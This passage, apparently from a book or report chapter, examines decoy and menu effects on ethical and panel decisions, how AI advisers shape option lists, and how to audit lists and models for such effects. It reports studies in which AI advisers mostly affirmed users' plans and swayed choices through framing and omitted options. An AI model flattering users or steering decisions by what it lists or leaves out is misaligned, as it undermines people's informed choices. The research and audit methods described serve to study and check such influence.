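Sorting a table in an ordinary way can strengthen the decoy effect. Suppose an official lists the three rescue plans by the crew's chance of coming back unhurt, from lowest to highest. Plan C comes first at 85 percent, then A at 90 and B at 95. This puts the decoy first, the target second and the competitor last, the order in which Hasan and colleagues found the strongest effect. Moving B between A and C should weaken the effect, but would also make it harder to notice that C is a worse version of A. Taking C off the list avoids the problem.

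Removing the figures would be a poor remedy because people need them to judge the plans. Adding pictures to the figures doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment with 1,945 people, Frederick and colleagues showed photos of television quality and asked some participants to rate the photos before choosing. Among those who rated them, the decoy again had a small effect, raising the target's share from 34 to 41 percent.

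### Moral philosophers and added options

A panel might hope that an ethicist would be harder to sway, and philosophers make a similar claim about themselves. They often test a theory by asking what seems right in an imagined case, but surveys have shown that lay people's reactions to such cases change with details that should not matter. Philosophers who use the "expertise defense" reply that these surveys don't threaten philosophy, because trained philosophers have better judgment about cases in their own field.

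Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two versions of this defense. According to the first, philosophers are far better than lay people at judging cases, just as chess masters are far better than ordinary players at judging positions. An average international master loses to an average club player less than 1 percent of the time, but studies comparing the verdicts of philosophers and lay people have found no comparable gap. According to the second, philosophers are only less influenced by irrelevant factors. The second version is the one that matters for the effects of a list of options.

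Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested this version with the footbridge dilemma in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, which extended Wiegmann and Meyer's earlier work with lay people. Experts and lay people judged the dilemma with two options and with six, in one order or the other. The experts had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics.

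Overall, adding options raised the ratings for pushing the man, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. When Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer compared those who saw two options first with those who saw six first, the difference was highly significant among the philosophers and not significant among the lay people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that philosophers are immune, but it doesn't show that they are more easily influenced than lay people, since an effect of the same size in both groups can be significant in one and not in the other.

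None of the moral views considered earlier justifies higher ratings for pushing when options are added, which counts against a philosopher who replies that the added options were relevant.

Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study that compared a decoy with four other influences. In one scenario, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but a fisherman will die as a result. The researchers asked some participants whether the man should do something that will result in the swimmers "being saved", and others whether he should do something that will result in the fisherman "being killed".

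| What varied | Moral philosophers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Question about the swimmers saved or the fisherman killed | No reliable effect | Clear effect |
| Which mental budget a cost seems to belong to | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| A decoy | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| The story told in the first or third person | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

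"Weak evidence" here means that the result passed a one-sided test, which counts only shifts in the predicted direction, but failed the usual two-sided test. Chance alone would produce a shift at least that large, in either direction, 5 to 10 percent of the time. Horvath and Wiegmann also ran five tests without adjusting for their number. The philosophers' clear effect would still be significant after that adjustment, but their decoy result would be even weaker evidence. All participants also saw the decoy scenario last, so the earlier scenarios may have affected their answers.

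With all five scenarios combined, both philosophers and lay people shifted. Lay people shifted somewhat more, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that philosophers are vulnerable is therefore much stronger for added options in the footbridge dilemma, and for descriptions of lives saved or lost, than for decoys.

More reflection may not help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) had already found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced philosophers as much as other people, and looked for conditions that would reduce this effect. According to Horvath, it was no smaller when philosophers were made to reflect before answering, or among those who said they were experts on the dilemmas or had stable opinions about them. Horvath suggests that philosophers lack the quick, frequent feedback on their judgments that makes chess players so good, since nobody can tell them the correct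 answer to the footbridge dilemma.

A better defense of philosophers' work is that they usually argue for their verdicts, and an experiment that collects only ratings doesn't test those arguments. This is a reason for a panel to ask an ethicist for an argument and check whether it still holds when an option is added or removed. For example, C is worse than A on the official's list, but that isn't a reason to choose A over B.

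### Groups that vote on a fixed list

The experiments on verdicts and settlements described earlier measured individual choices, whereas real juries and panels decide together. Even without any discussion, voting can magnify a menu effect. Suppose each member of a committee has a 45 percent chance of choosing plan A when the list includes a decoy for B, and a 55 percent chance when it includes a decoy for A. Nobody votes for the decoys, and members vote independently. If p is the chance that one member chooses A, then the chance that A wins a committee of n members, where n is odd, is

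P(A wins) = sum of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k greater than n/2.

| Members | A wins with a decoy for B | A wins with a decoy for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 15 | 35% | 65% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |

A shift of 10 percentage points in individual choices can become a shift of almost 70 points in the decisions of a large panel. A larger panel is less likely to reach an unusual result by chance, but its size doesn't protect it against an influence that pushes all its members the same way. This amplification matters mainly when opinion is close to evenly divided. If individual support for A rose from 75 to 85 percent, A would almost always win a large vote on either list.

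Discussion might reduce the effect, because one group member may point out that plan C is irrelevant and the others may agree. Talking also gives people time to think, and Kato and colleagues cite several studies in which people who relied on intuition, or whose mental energy was depleted, were more susceptible to decoys.

Group discussion could also strengthen the effect of a decoy. A decoy works partly because people notice that C is worse than A, so a member who points this out may make A more appealing to the others. Members must also justify their choices to one another, and Simonson found that decoys had a larger effect on students who expected their class to judge them. Even a good argument may not undo a first impression. Horvath describes a 2017 experiment by Wysocki in which neither an argument for a verdict nor one against it had a significant effect on people's judgments about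 an imagined case.

Little direct evidence helps decide between these possibilities. In 2006, Slaughter, Bagger and Li studied decoys in group hiring decisions. Hiring resembles a panel's work in some ways, but members of a hiring group usually share an employer's aim, while citizens may disagree about what a rescue should achieve. No experiment appears to have tested whether discussion strengthens or weakens decoy or compromise effects in ethical decisions by juries, ethics committees or citizens' assemblies.

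The gap may exist partly because group studies need so many participants. A group of five produces one decision, so researchers can't treat its members' answers as five independent results. If decoys affect individuals as strongly as in the earlier calculation about writing options first, showing that discussion removes the effect would take about 240 individual decisions and 240 group decisions on each of the two lists. The groups alone would require about 2,400 people.

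### Discussion that adds options

Panels usually suggest changes to the list they are discussing. A member may propose combining boats with a helicopter, which could be better than any plan the official offered. Another may suggest a different route for plan A that turns out to be more dangerous, and so create plan C by accident.

In either case, comparing votes before and after the discussion won't show what the discussion did. Suppose A gains 14 votes after a meeting in which someone proposed C. A gained just as many in the opening example, where nobody discussed anything, so the gain isn't evidence that A's supporters argued well.

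A panel can separate the two influences by discussing and voting on the original list before anyone adds to it. It can then take proposals, remove any that are plainly worse than another plan, and vote again. If A gains support only in the second vote, the members should ask what they learned from the new proposals that makes A better than B.

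## When an AI adviser writes the list

An AI adviser to a panel can comment on a list of options that other people wrote, add options to it, or write the whole list. A comment can only change which of the listed options people choose. An addition gives them another option, which they can reject. But if the adviser writes the whole list, nobody can vote for a plan it leaves out unless someone notices the omission.

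### Commenting on somebody else's list

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organization, tested AI comments using the magazine choice that Frederick and colleagues had offered to picnickers. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes how 3,793 British and American adults chose between online access for $59 and online and print access for $125. Half of them also saw the print-only decoy at $125.

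BIT randomly assigned people to answer without AI, with the option to click for advice from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, or only after sending it at least one message. Another group also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed their AI to ask questions instead of giving answers. The shares in the table come from BIT's regression, which adjusts for age, income and other characteristics.

| Group | Finished the survey | Chose the $59 option without the decoy | With the decoy |
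|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 78% | 68% |
| Could click for AI advice | 83% | 83% | 65% |
| Had to consult the AI | 70% | 85% | 55% |
| Had to consult an AI that asked questions | 65% | 81% | 64% |

Without AI, the decoy did not raise the share of people who chose the $125 package, so there was no attraction effect. The share who chose the cheap option still fell by 10 percentage points, so about a tenth of people must have picked the decoy. Among people who had to consult the AI, the cheap option's share fell by 30 points. BIT used this drop as its measure of the decoy effect, but it may include people who picked the decoy, so the package may have gained somewhat less than 30 points.

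BIT's trials of the AI suggest a reason. With two options on the list, the AI could describe the $125 price as a trick to influence the reader, which pushed people towards the cheap option. With three options, it could correctly identify the decoy, warn that the decoy pushes people towards the package, and still recommend the package as the most logical choice "based on a direct comparison".

The uneven dropout weakens this result. People had to wait up to ten seconds for each AI reply, and those who finished were younger and less likely to have a job than those who gave up. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could have greatly reduced or reversed the difference between the groups. The AI also had no detectable effect on how people answered a later decoy question about gym memberships, which everyone answered without its help.

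AI comments helped more on problems with a clearly best answer. In one, people had paid a nonrefundable $30 or $300 for a hotel meeting room before a library offered a better one for free. Without AI, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid $30. Among people who had to consult the AI, the gap was 16 points. A choice between subscriptions has no clearly best answer for the AI to identify, because it depends on what the reader wants.

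BIT also asked about the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Without AI, about 85 percent of people thought it acceptable to switch the train and 14 percent to shove the man. The AI that asked questions reduced this gap by 14 points, almost entirely because acceptance of shoving rose to about 27 percent. BIT thinks the questions made people notice how similar the cases are and answer more consistently. But the regression appears to use only one answer per person, so it may compare people who saw different dilemmas first. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily better, since someone who objects to using a person as a means has a reason to treat the cases differently.

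An adviser can also influence people without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to promote any values or recommend an action. A control group instead read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The conversations moved people's stated priorities towards personal interests, such as achievement, and away from obligations to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift had mostly disappeared by the next task.

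Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that an early version of ChatGPT swayed people's judgments of trolley dilemmas, and that people underestimated its influence. Newer evidence shows that people can also trust an adviser without following it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, most of whom decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but by a rough calculation the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1.

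People rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it mostly agreed with the people it advised. It affirmed their plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that adapts to each person is less able to push everyone in one direction, but it is also less likely to mention an option the person would dislike.

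### Adding options

Adding an option can change far more people's choices than a comment usually does. Choi and colleagues extended a set of dilemmas with two new options each. One was always a compromise, and the other changed the problem, for example by involving someone whom the original options ignored. People chose one of the new options about as often when GPT-5 had written them (62.2 percent) as when humans had (60.4 percent). If most of a panel chooses an option that the adviser added, the adviser has changed the outcome, but the members have seen the option and can say why they prefer it.

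The AI systems in the study responded differently. On average, 15 models chose the additions 41 percent of the time when humans had written them and 82 percent when GPT-5 had. Humans and GPT-5 wrote for different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a panel that asks an AI to add options should be wary of letting an AI rank them too. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) gives another reason to keep these tasks apart. It found that language models gave balanced answers to contested questions but took definite positions when they had to act as judges.

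Suggestions from an AI may also narrow the range of options people think of on their own. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, in which using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was stronger in tightly constrained tasks than in open-ended ones, and many policy decisions are tightly constrained.

How an AI takes part seems to affect how varied people's ideas are. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after an AI asked them questions. When the AI made suggestions instead, their ideas became less varied in one task but not in a product-invention task. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no narrowing when the suggestions came from deliberately varied AI characters, though the experiment was small. A panel could therefore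 have its AI ask who might be harmed by every plan so far before it proposes any of its own.

### Measuring what an AI leaves out

Judging a list that an AI wrote alone requires something to compare it with. Let H be the set of positions that people hold or consider defensible, and M the set on the AI's list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines

coverage = (number of positions in both M and H) / (number in H)

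validity = (number of positions in both M and H) / (number in M).

Suppose people would seriously support eight flood plans, and an AI lists five plans, four of which are among the eight. Its coverage is 50 percent (four of the eight) and its validity is 80 percent (four of its five). Both figures depend on who compiled the list of eight. If they left out the farmers downstream, an AI that also left out the farmers would get a good score.

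In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured coverage with 1,208 Americans and 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers from eight AI models represented their own views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

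One study found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the 61 percent of people who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position would cover 66 percent of people but only two of the six viewpoints, or 33 percent. Across all the questions, the average answer covered 39 percent of viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight AI models represented it raised coverage to only 69 percent.

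That last figure suggests that the models had many of the same gaps. If each had covered a random 39 percent of viewpoints independently of the others, together they would have covered

1 − (1 − 0.39)^8 = 98 percent.

People seem better at thinking of what others miss. The average Seagate executive named 36 percent of the company's aims, but six executives together would have named about 90 percent, not counting any aims that all of them overlooked.

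These coverage figures don't mean that AI advisers omit 61 percent of the options in a decision. The models were answering questions about what should be done, not listing every position, and an answer can mention a view without satisfying the people who hold it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

High coverage also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of an answer, and that long answers are harder to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but an official who chooses the adviser that seems most neutral could end up with a narrower list.

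### Which options go missing

The omissions follow some patterns. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared AI and human judgments on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6 percent of their references to values, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. The models matched the balance of human opinion well when people agreed but poorly when people were divided, which is when a panel most needs a full list.

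*POW* (2025) found that most models seldom expressed authoritarian-left or right-wing liberal positions. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and found a similar tilt in all four. It attributes the tilt to public debate, which focuses far more on housing and youth unemployment than on pensions and long-term health spending. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models would divert the trolley in the standard dilemma and one declined to choose. When pressed, all eight approved of stealing a drug to save a dying wife.

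Researchers disagree about how alike AI answers are in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the text of answers to open-ended requests and reported average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between different models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will share some wording. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the earlier study's threshold for high similarity, but the original answers passed it two to three times as often. With 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of 750 answers used the river metaphor, and the remaining variety came largely from answers that offered several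 metaphors instead of one.

A panel can use the finding that the less common ideas were available. An AI that gives only its best answer will probably give a common one, so it is better to ask for many options and then for others unlike them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. It may also help if the panel doesn't share its opinion, because *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was known.

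The gaps can do harm because AI systems may omit good ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested this by measuring how much human answers differed from GPT-5-mini's. In one task, 1,018 people suggested solutions to a conflict between individuals. Raters judged the solutions that differed more from the AI's to be more original and about equal in quality. In another task, people suggested uses for a brick, and their ideas covered a wider range than those of 66 models combined.

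### Drafting statements for a vote

An AI can also write a list from what voters have said. Many online consultations let people vote only on statements that other participants submitted, so a view that nobody expressed well may get little support. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes treating every possible statement as a candidate. Its process collected free-text opinions from 100 people and produced five statements to represent them. A language model estimated how much each person would agree with any statement and wrote new ones that groups of participants were likely to support.

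The selection follows a stronger version of a rule from the theory of elections called justified representation. In the basic version, with 100 people and five places on the list, each place corresponds to 20 people. If any 20 people would all agree with some possible statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the final list. The rule covers statements that nobody has written yet, so a large group can't lose its place just because nobody drafted its position.

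The guarantee depends on how well the model performs, however. If the AI can't write the statement that 20 people would support, or wrongly predicts that they would reject it, the list may leave them out. A group of ten has no guarantee, even if its plan is the best one. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the approach to statements of different lengths. Whatever the method, the participants should see the draft list and be able to add to it before the vote.

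### How far a list can decide a verdict

An omission can decide a verdict completely, but only if the missing option would have won and nobody restores it:

P(the omission changes the winner) = P(the option would have won) × P(nobody restores it).

Suppose 45 of 100 panel members would choose a plan that combines boats with a helicopter, while 30 would choose plan A and 25 plan B. An AI lists only A and B. If 30 of the 45 then choose B and 15 choose A, B wins 55 to 45, although it would have come last on the full list.

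Suppose each of a group's n members independently has the same small chance r of thinking of the combined plan and proposing it. The chance that nobody proposes it is then (1 − r)^n.

| Chance that each member proposes the missing plan | Nobody does, 15 members | Nobody does, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 86% | 37% |

A large panel will almost certainly restore the plan if each member has a 5 percent chance of proposing it. If a polished AI list reduces that chance to 1 percent, the panel will miss the plan more than a third of the time. The experiments with pruned fault trees suggest that such a drop is possible, since people who saw an incomplete diagram noticed little of what was missing. Having members write their own options before consulting the AI would help keep each member's chance of proposing the plan high.

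Decoys, middle positions and comments leave every option available and only change how often each is chosen. If such an effect moves some percentage points from the leading option to its only serious rival, the lead shrinks by twice that number, so the winner changes only if the lead was smaller than that. A shift of 9 points, the average gain in Huber and colleagues' experiment, turns a result of 54 to 46 into 45 to 55, but it turns 70 to 30 into 61 to 39, and the same option still wins.

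How often this matters depends on how many decisions are close. If leads were spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, a 9-point shift from the leader to the runner-up would reverse 18 percent of decisions. A drafter who didn't know which option was ahead would help the leader half the time and reverse only about 9 percent. These percentages are illustrative, since real panels may meet mainly to settle close questions. In BIT's experiment, the cheap subscription lost 30 points and still got 55 percent of the choices.

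Whoever writes a list can therefore determine almost any verdict by leaving options out, if nobody adds to it. Once the list includes every serious option, its other effects should determine the verdict mainly in close cases. An official or AI that knows which cases are close, and can choose a decoy to suit each one, would have more influence than these averages imply.

### One adviser with many users

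OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use its products each week. Only some of them want help with an ethical decision, but at that scale, even rarely omitting an option could affect many decisions.

Suppose 1,000 flooded towns each ask an AI for a list of plans, and each list has a 10 percent chance of omitting the best one. If the omissions are independent, about 100 towns will miss the best plan, and they can later copy the other 900. If every town gets the same list, 100 towns will still miss the plan on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that none do and a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 do, leaving no town to copy. This problem is known as algorithmic monoculture. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes research that found that relying on a shared model can produce the same errors in many places.

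Shifts in opinion work in a similar way. Suppose each person's list raises or lowers their chance of choosing plan A by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two people's shifts is ρ. The average shift among n people then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ is 10 percentage points and there are a million people, independent shifts almost cancel out, and the average shift is typically 0.01 points. If people's shifts have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average shift is typically 5 points, and adding more people barely reduces it.

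Real advisers fall somewhere between these cases. People describe their problems differently, so an AI that agrees with everyone will push users in different directions. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three AI systems moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, and the advice those people wrote still did not become detectably more alike. Checking whether users give similar answers could therefore miss a shared influence.

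Shared omissions matter most for choices that nobody can undo. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then reflect for a long time before taking any irreversible step. A long reflection gives people more chances to restore a missing option. If someone has a 1 percent chance each year of proposing the option and being taken seriously, the chance that it is still missing is 37 percent after one century and 0.7 percent after five centuries.

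This argument fails if everyone reflects with advisers that keep suggesting the same options, because the yearly chance could then fall close to zero. A long reflection would need some groups that work without AI, advisers with different training, and a right to add options until the final decision. Participants would also need to be suspicious of a close result, since a small bias shared by the advisers could have produced it and nobody could correct the mistake later.

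### Options that people miss

A list that people write without AI isn't necessarily more complete. Bond and colleagues found that people left out more than half of their own aims, and experts can all miss the same things, just as AI models do. Choi and colleagues report that when alternatives for the same moral dilemmas were compared head to head, GPT-5's compromises won 58 percent of their comparisons and human ones won 29 percent. Among alternatives that changed the problem, GPT-5's won 68 percent and human ones 24 percent. On feasibility alone, however, GPT-5's problem-changing alternatives did about as well as the human ones (44 and 43 percent).

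*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared proposals from human researchers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o for China's social security system. The AI proposals connected health care, finance and civil affairs, which human specialists tend to treat separately. The models differed in how well their proposals suited local ethics, traditions and resources. The study recommends that people define the problem, AI generate a range of options, and experts evaluate them.

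A flood panel could follow the same order, so that members write their own plans before they see the AI's. The panel could then give two or three different models its aims, without saying which plan it favors, and ask each for plans missing from the members' list. If a model suggests landing the helicopter on the school roof, the panel should ask an engineer whether the roof would hold before anyone votes for that plan.

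## Testing a list before deciding from it

Once the panel has merged its own plans with the AI's and asked the engineer about the school roof, it can test whether the resulting draft list favors one of the leading plans. The panel is too small to be its own test group, so before it votes, it needs answers from several hundred other people who resemble those the decision will affect.

### The audit

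A committee or an outside auditor could work through these steps:

1. Keep a log of every proposal, noting who made it, who removed or reworded it, and why. The log would reveal, for example, that the official who favors plan A also proposed plan C and struck out the boats.
2. Compare the options in pairs. Mark any option that another one dominates, and any two that differ only in detail.
3. Draw up a rival list that differs from the draft in one respect, such as leaving out a suspect option. If the lists differ in two respects, nobody can tell which difference moved the votes.
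4. Before collecting any answers, write down which shifts would be legitimate, how large a shift would matter, and what the committee will do in each case.
5. Assign people to the lists at random. Giving one list to morning visitors and the other to evening visitors won't do, because retired people may come in the morning and commuters in the evening. Describe the shared options in the same words on both lists, and vary their order.
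6. Divide the odds of A to B on the draft list by the odds on the rival list. If the list makes no difference, the result should be close to 1. Also check whether adding an option raised the share of an existing one, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

### Which lists to compare

The right comparison depends on what the committee wants to know.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
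|---|---|---|
| A and B, against A, B and C | Whether adding C changes the odds or raises A's share | Whether C itself matters, or any third option would do the same |
| A, B and a decoy for A, against A, B and a decoy for B | Whether moving the decoy changes the choice when the number of options stays the same | What people would choose with no decoy |
| Ratings from people who each see only one plan | How many people find each plan acceptable | Which plan people would choose if they accept both |

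Comparing a list that has a decoy for A with one that has a decoy for B needs far fewer people than testing the effect of adding a single decoy. If a decoy for A raises A's share from 50 to 60 percent and a decoy for B lowers it to 40, the two lists differ by 20 points, and just under 100 people per list would usually be enough to detect that. Detecting the 10-point change from adding one decoy takes about 390 per list. Moving the decoy is therefore an efficient way to learn whether people are easily swayed on a question, but a committee deciding whether to keep C needs the larger trial.

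Rating plans separately removes the list's influence only if each person sees a single plan. In a study by Shallow and colleagues, students rated trolley options that appeared together, and their ratings still depended on which other options were shown. But someone who sees only plan B doesn't know that another plan would rescue 30 more people. It helps to give everyone the same background facts, such as how many people are stranded.

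### A worked example

Suppose the council wants a standing plan for the next flood and has two months to choose one. The auditor starts with the log.

| Proposal | People rescued | Crew's chance of safe return | Proposed by | Auditor's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | Pilots | Keep |
| A, from another landing field | 90 | 90% | Panel member | Near-duplicate: merge with A |
| B | 60 | 95% | Hospital | Keep |
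| C | 90 | 85% | Ministry official | A dominates it |
| Boats and a helicopter | – | – | AI adviser | Official removed it; engineer confirms that the current is too strong |

The official wants C to stay on the list, so the auditor compares A, B and C with a rival list of only A and B. The council decides that a change in A's share from 50 to 60 percent would matter. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed for each list is roughly

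n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor recruits 390 people for each list.

Both groups get the same briefing, which includes the level of danger that officials consider acceptable. The council agrees in advance that, given this briefing, C gives nobody a reason to prefer A to B. If C changes the result, the council will use the list without C. If the leading plan on that list is ahead by less than 10 points, the council will also collect separate ratings and adopt the plan that more people find acceptable.

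| List | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 187 (48%) | 203 (52%) | – | 0.92 |
| With C | 230 (59%) | 152 (39%) | 8 (2%) | 1.51 |

The odds ratio is 1.51 / 0.92, or 1.64, with plausible values from 1.2 to 2.2. A's share is 11 points higher with C on the list, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 trials, so the council drops C.

B's lead on the shorter list is only 16 votes, which could easily be due to chance. The auditor asks another 400 people to judge one plan each. Of the 200 who see A, 142 find it acceptable (71 percent), compared with 168 of the 200 who see B (84 percent). The council adopts B and publishes all the results.

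If C had raised A's share by only 5 points, a trial with 390 people per list would have had about a 30 percent chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take nearly 1,600 people per list. So a result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that a list is harmless.

A trial also provides no evidence about untested lists. Ten options can form 1,013 different lists of two or more. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of IIA with a low worst-case error needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. An auditor can't check every list, so it makes sense to start with the logged additions and removals that somebody had a motive to make.

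### When the lists disagree

The council could discard C because nobody had a reason to want it. The decision is harder when the disputed option has supporters, as a 2-meter levee might, because leaving it out would misrepresent them.

If the vote is advisory, the committee can report both results and say that the public's preference depends on the list. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the average depends on which lists the auditor tested. If the committee has to decide, separate ratings of each plan can help, but they tend to favor a plan that few people object to over one that many people strongly want.

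The committee can also look at the reasons people gave. Suppose people who saw the longer list often mention that the river has risen faster in recent years, which they learned from the description of the added option. That fact is relevant to every levee height, so the auditor should tell both groups and run the trial again. If people can say only that the 3-meter levee seemed moderate, the committee has no new argument for it. The committee should choose its method before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to trust the list whose winner it likes.

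### Putting an AI adviser through the same test

An AI model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so an auditor can try many more lists on a model than on people. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev this way in October 2026. Jev is a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The 299,463 calls to the model cost $6.79 in total.

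Jev classified bank customers' messages, other user requests and news stories. For each text, Rajput and colleagues measured the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label, then added another option. They repeated the calls and varied the order to separate real shifts from random differences between identical calls.

All five kinds of added option changed the odds, even an unrelated topic that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. In the two main sets of texts, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Longer lists produced larger shifts. When the extra options were unrelated to the text, the typical factor was 1.3 with four options and 2.8 with 255.

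These shifts seldom changed the answer. Adding an option changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6 percent of the bank messages, and for 15 percent when the option was a reworded copy of the wrong answer. The shifts matter more to someone who relies on the probabilities, because 70 percent on one list isn't equivalent to 70 percent on another.

The reworded copy of the wrong answer corresponds to the red bus. Luce's rule predicted that adding it would cut the correct label's probability from 66 to 49 percent. Elimination by aspects predicted that the correct label would lose nothing and that the wrong answer and its copy would split their combined probability equally. The correct label fell only to 64 percent, between the two predictions, and the copy received about a third of the pair's probability instead of half.

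The study tested text classification, not ethical choices, and each text had a correct label. It also added no dominated decoys, so it doesn't show whether Jev is subject to the attraction effect.

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, November 2026) found similar shifts in another classifier, an open model called Laya. Longer lists helped the correct answer against a given rival in Laya, whereas long lists of unrelated options had hurt it in Jev. An auditor therefore can't use one formula to correct for list length in every model.

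Investment choices are closer to policy choices because they have no single correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, to choose between investments that differed in risk and return, then added a third that was plainly worse. The models reliably rejected it, but adding it changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Their ranking of those two was mostly stable, so the change mattered mainly when a model was close to indifferent between them.

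Models that favored an option because of its position also tended to have the largest shifts, so an auditor should vary the order. An auditor also can't assume that models react as people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of products. Order, ratings, prices and sales messages each moved people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, but moved some models' choices by more than 90 points.

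### Scoring options one by one

Rajput and colleagues also tested a remedy. Instead of giving Jev a list, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding options then made almost no difference to the scores, even when Jev received all the questions in one call. But taking the highest-scoring option was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev pick from a list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69 percent with separate questions and 85 percent with a list.

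Research on AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, suggests why separate scores can be less accurate than direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 and gave identical scores to 67 percent of pairs. When the researchers asked it to compare tied answers directly, it nearly always picked one, and was 78.5 percent accurate on pairs where one answer really was better.

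Direct comparisons can also suggest differences that aren't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. The model still picked winners when it compared the answers, and for many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone or extra length, swayed comparisons more than they swayed separate scores.

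A committee could therefore ask an AI adviser to judge each plan in a separate conversation, and discard only those it consistently finds unacceptable. The adviser could then compare the remaining plans in pairs, several times and in both orders. If the winner keeps changing, the committee should record a tie. Khan and colleagues found that combining pairwise answers came within 4.7 points of their model's accuracy with the full list. Averaging over ten orders did not reliably improve accuracy, so reversing the order is more useful for detecting order effects than for correcting them.

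For an ethical choice, nobody can calculate how much separate scoring reduces accuracy, because there is no list of correct answers to compare the scores with. The committee can still check the adviser's reasons, as it would check an ethicist's.

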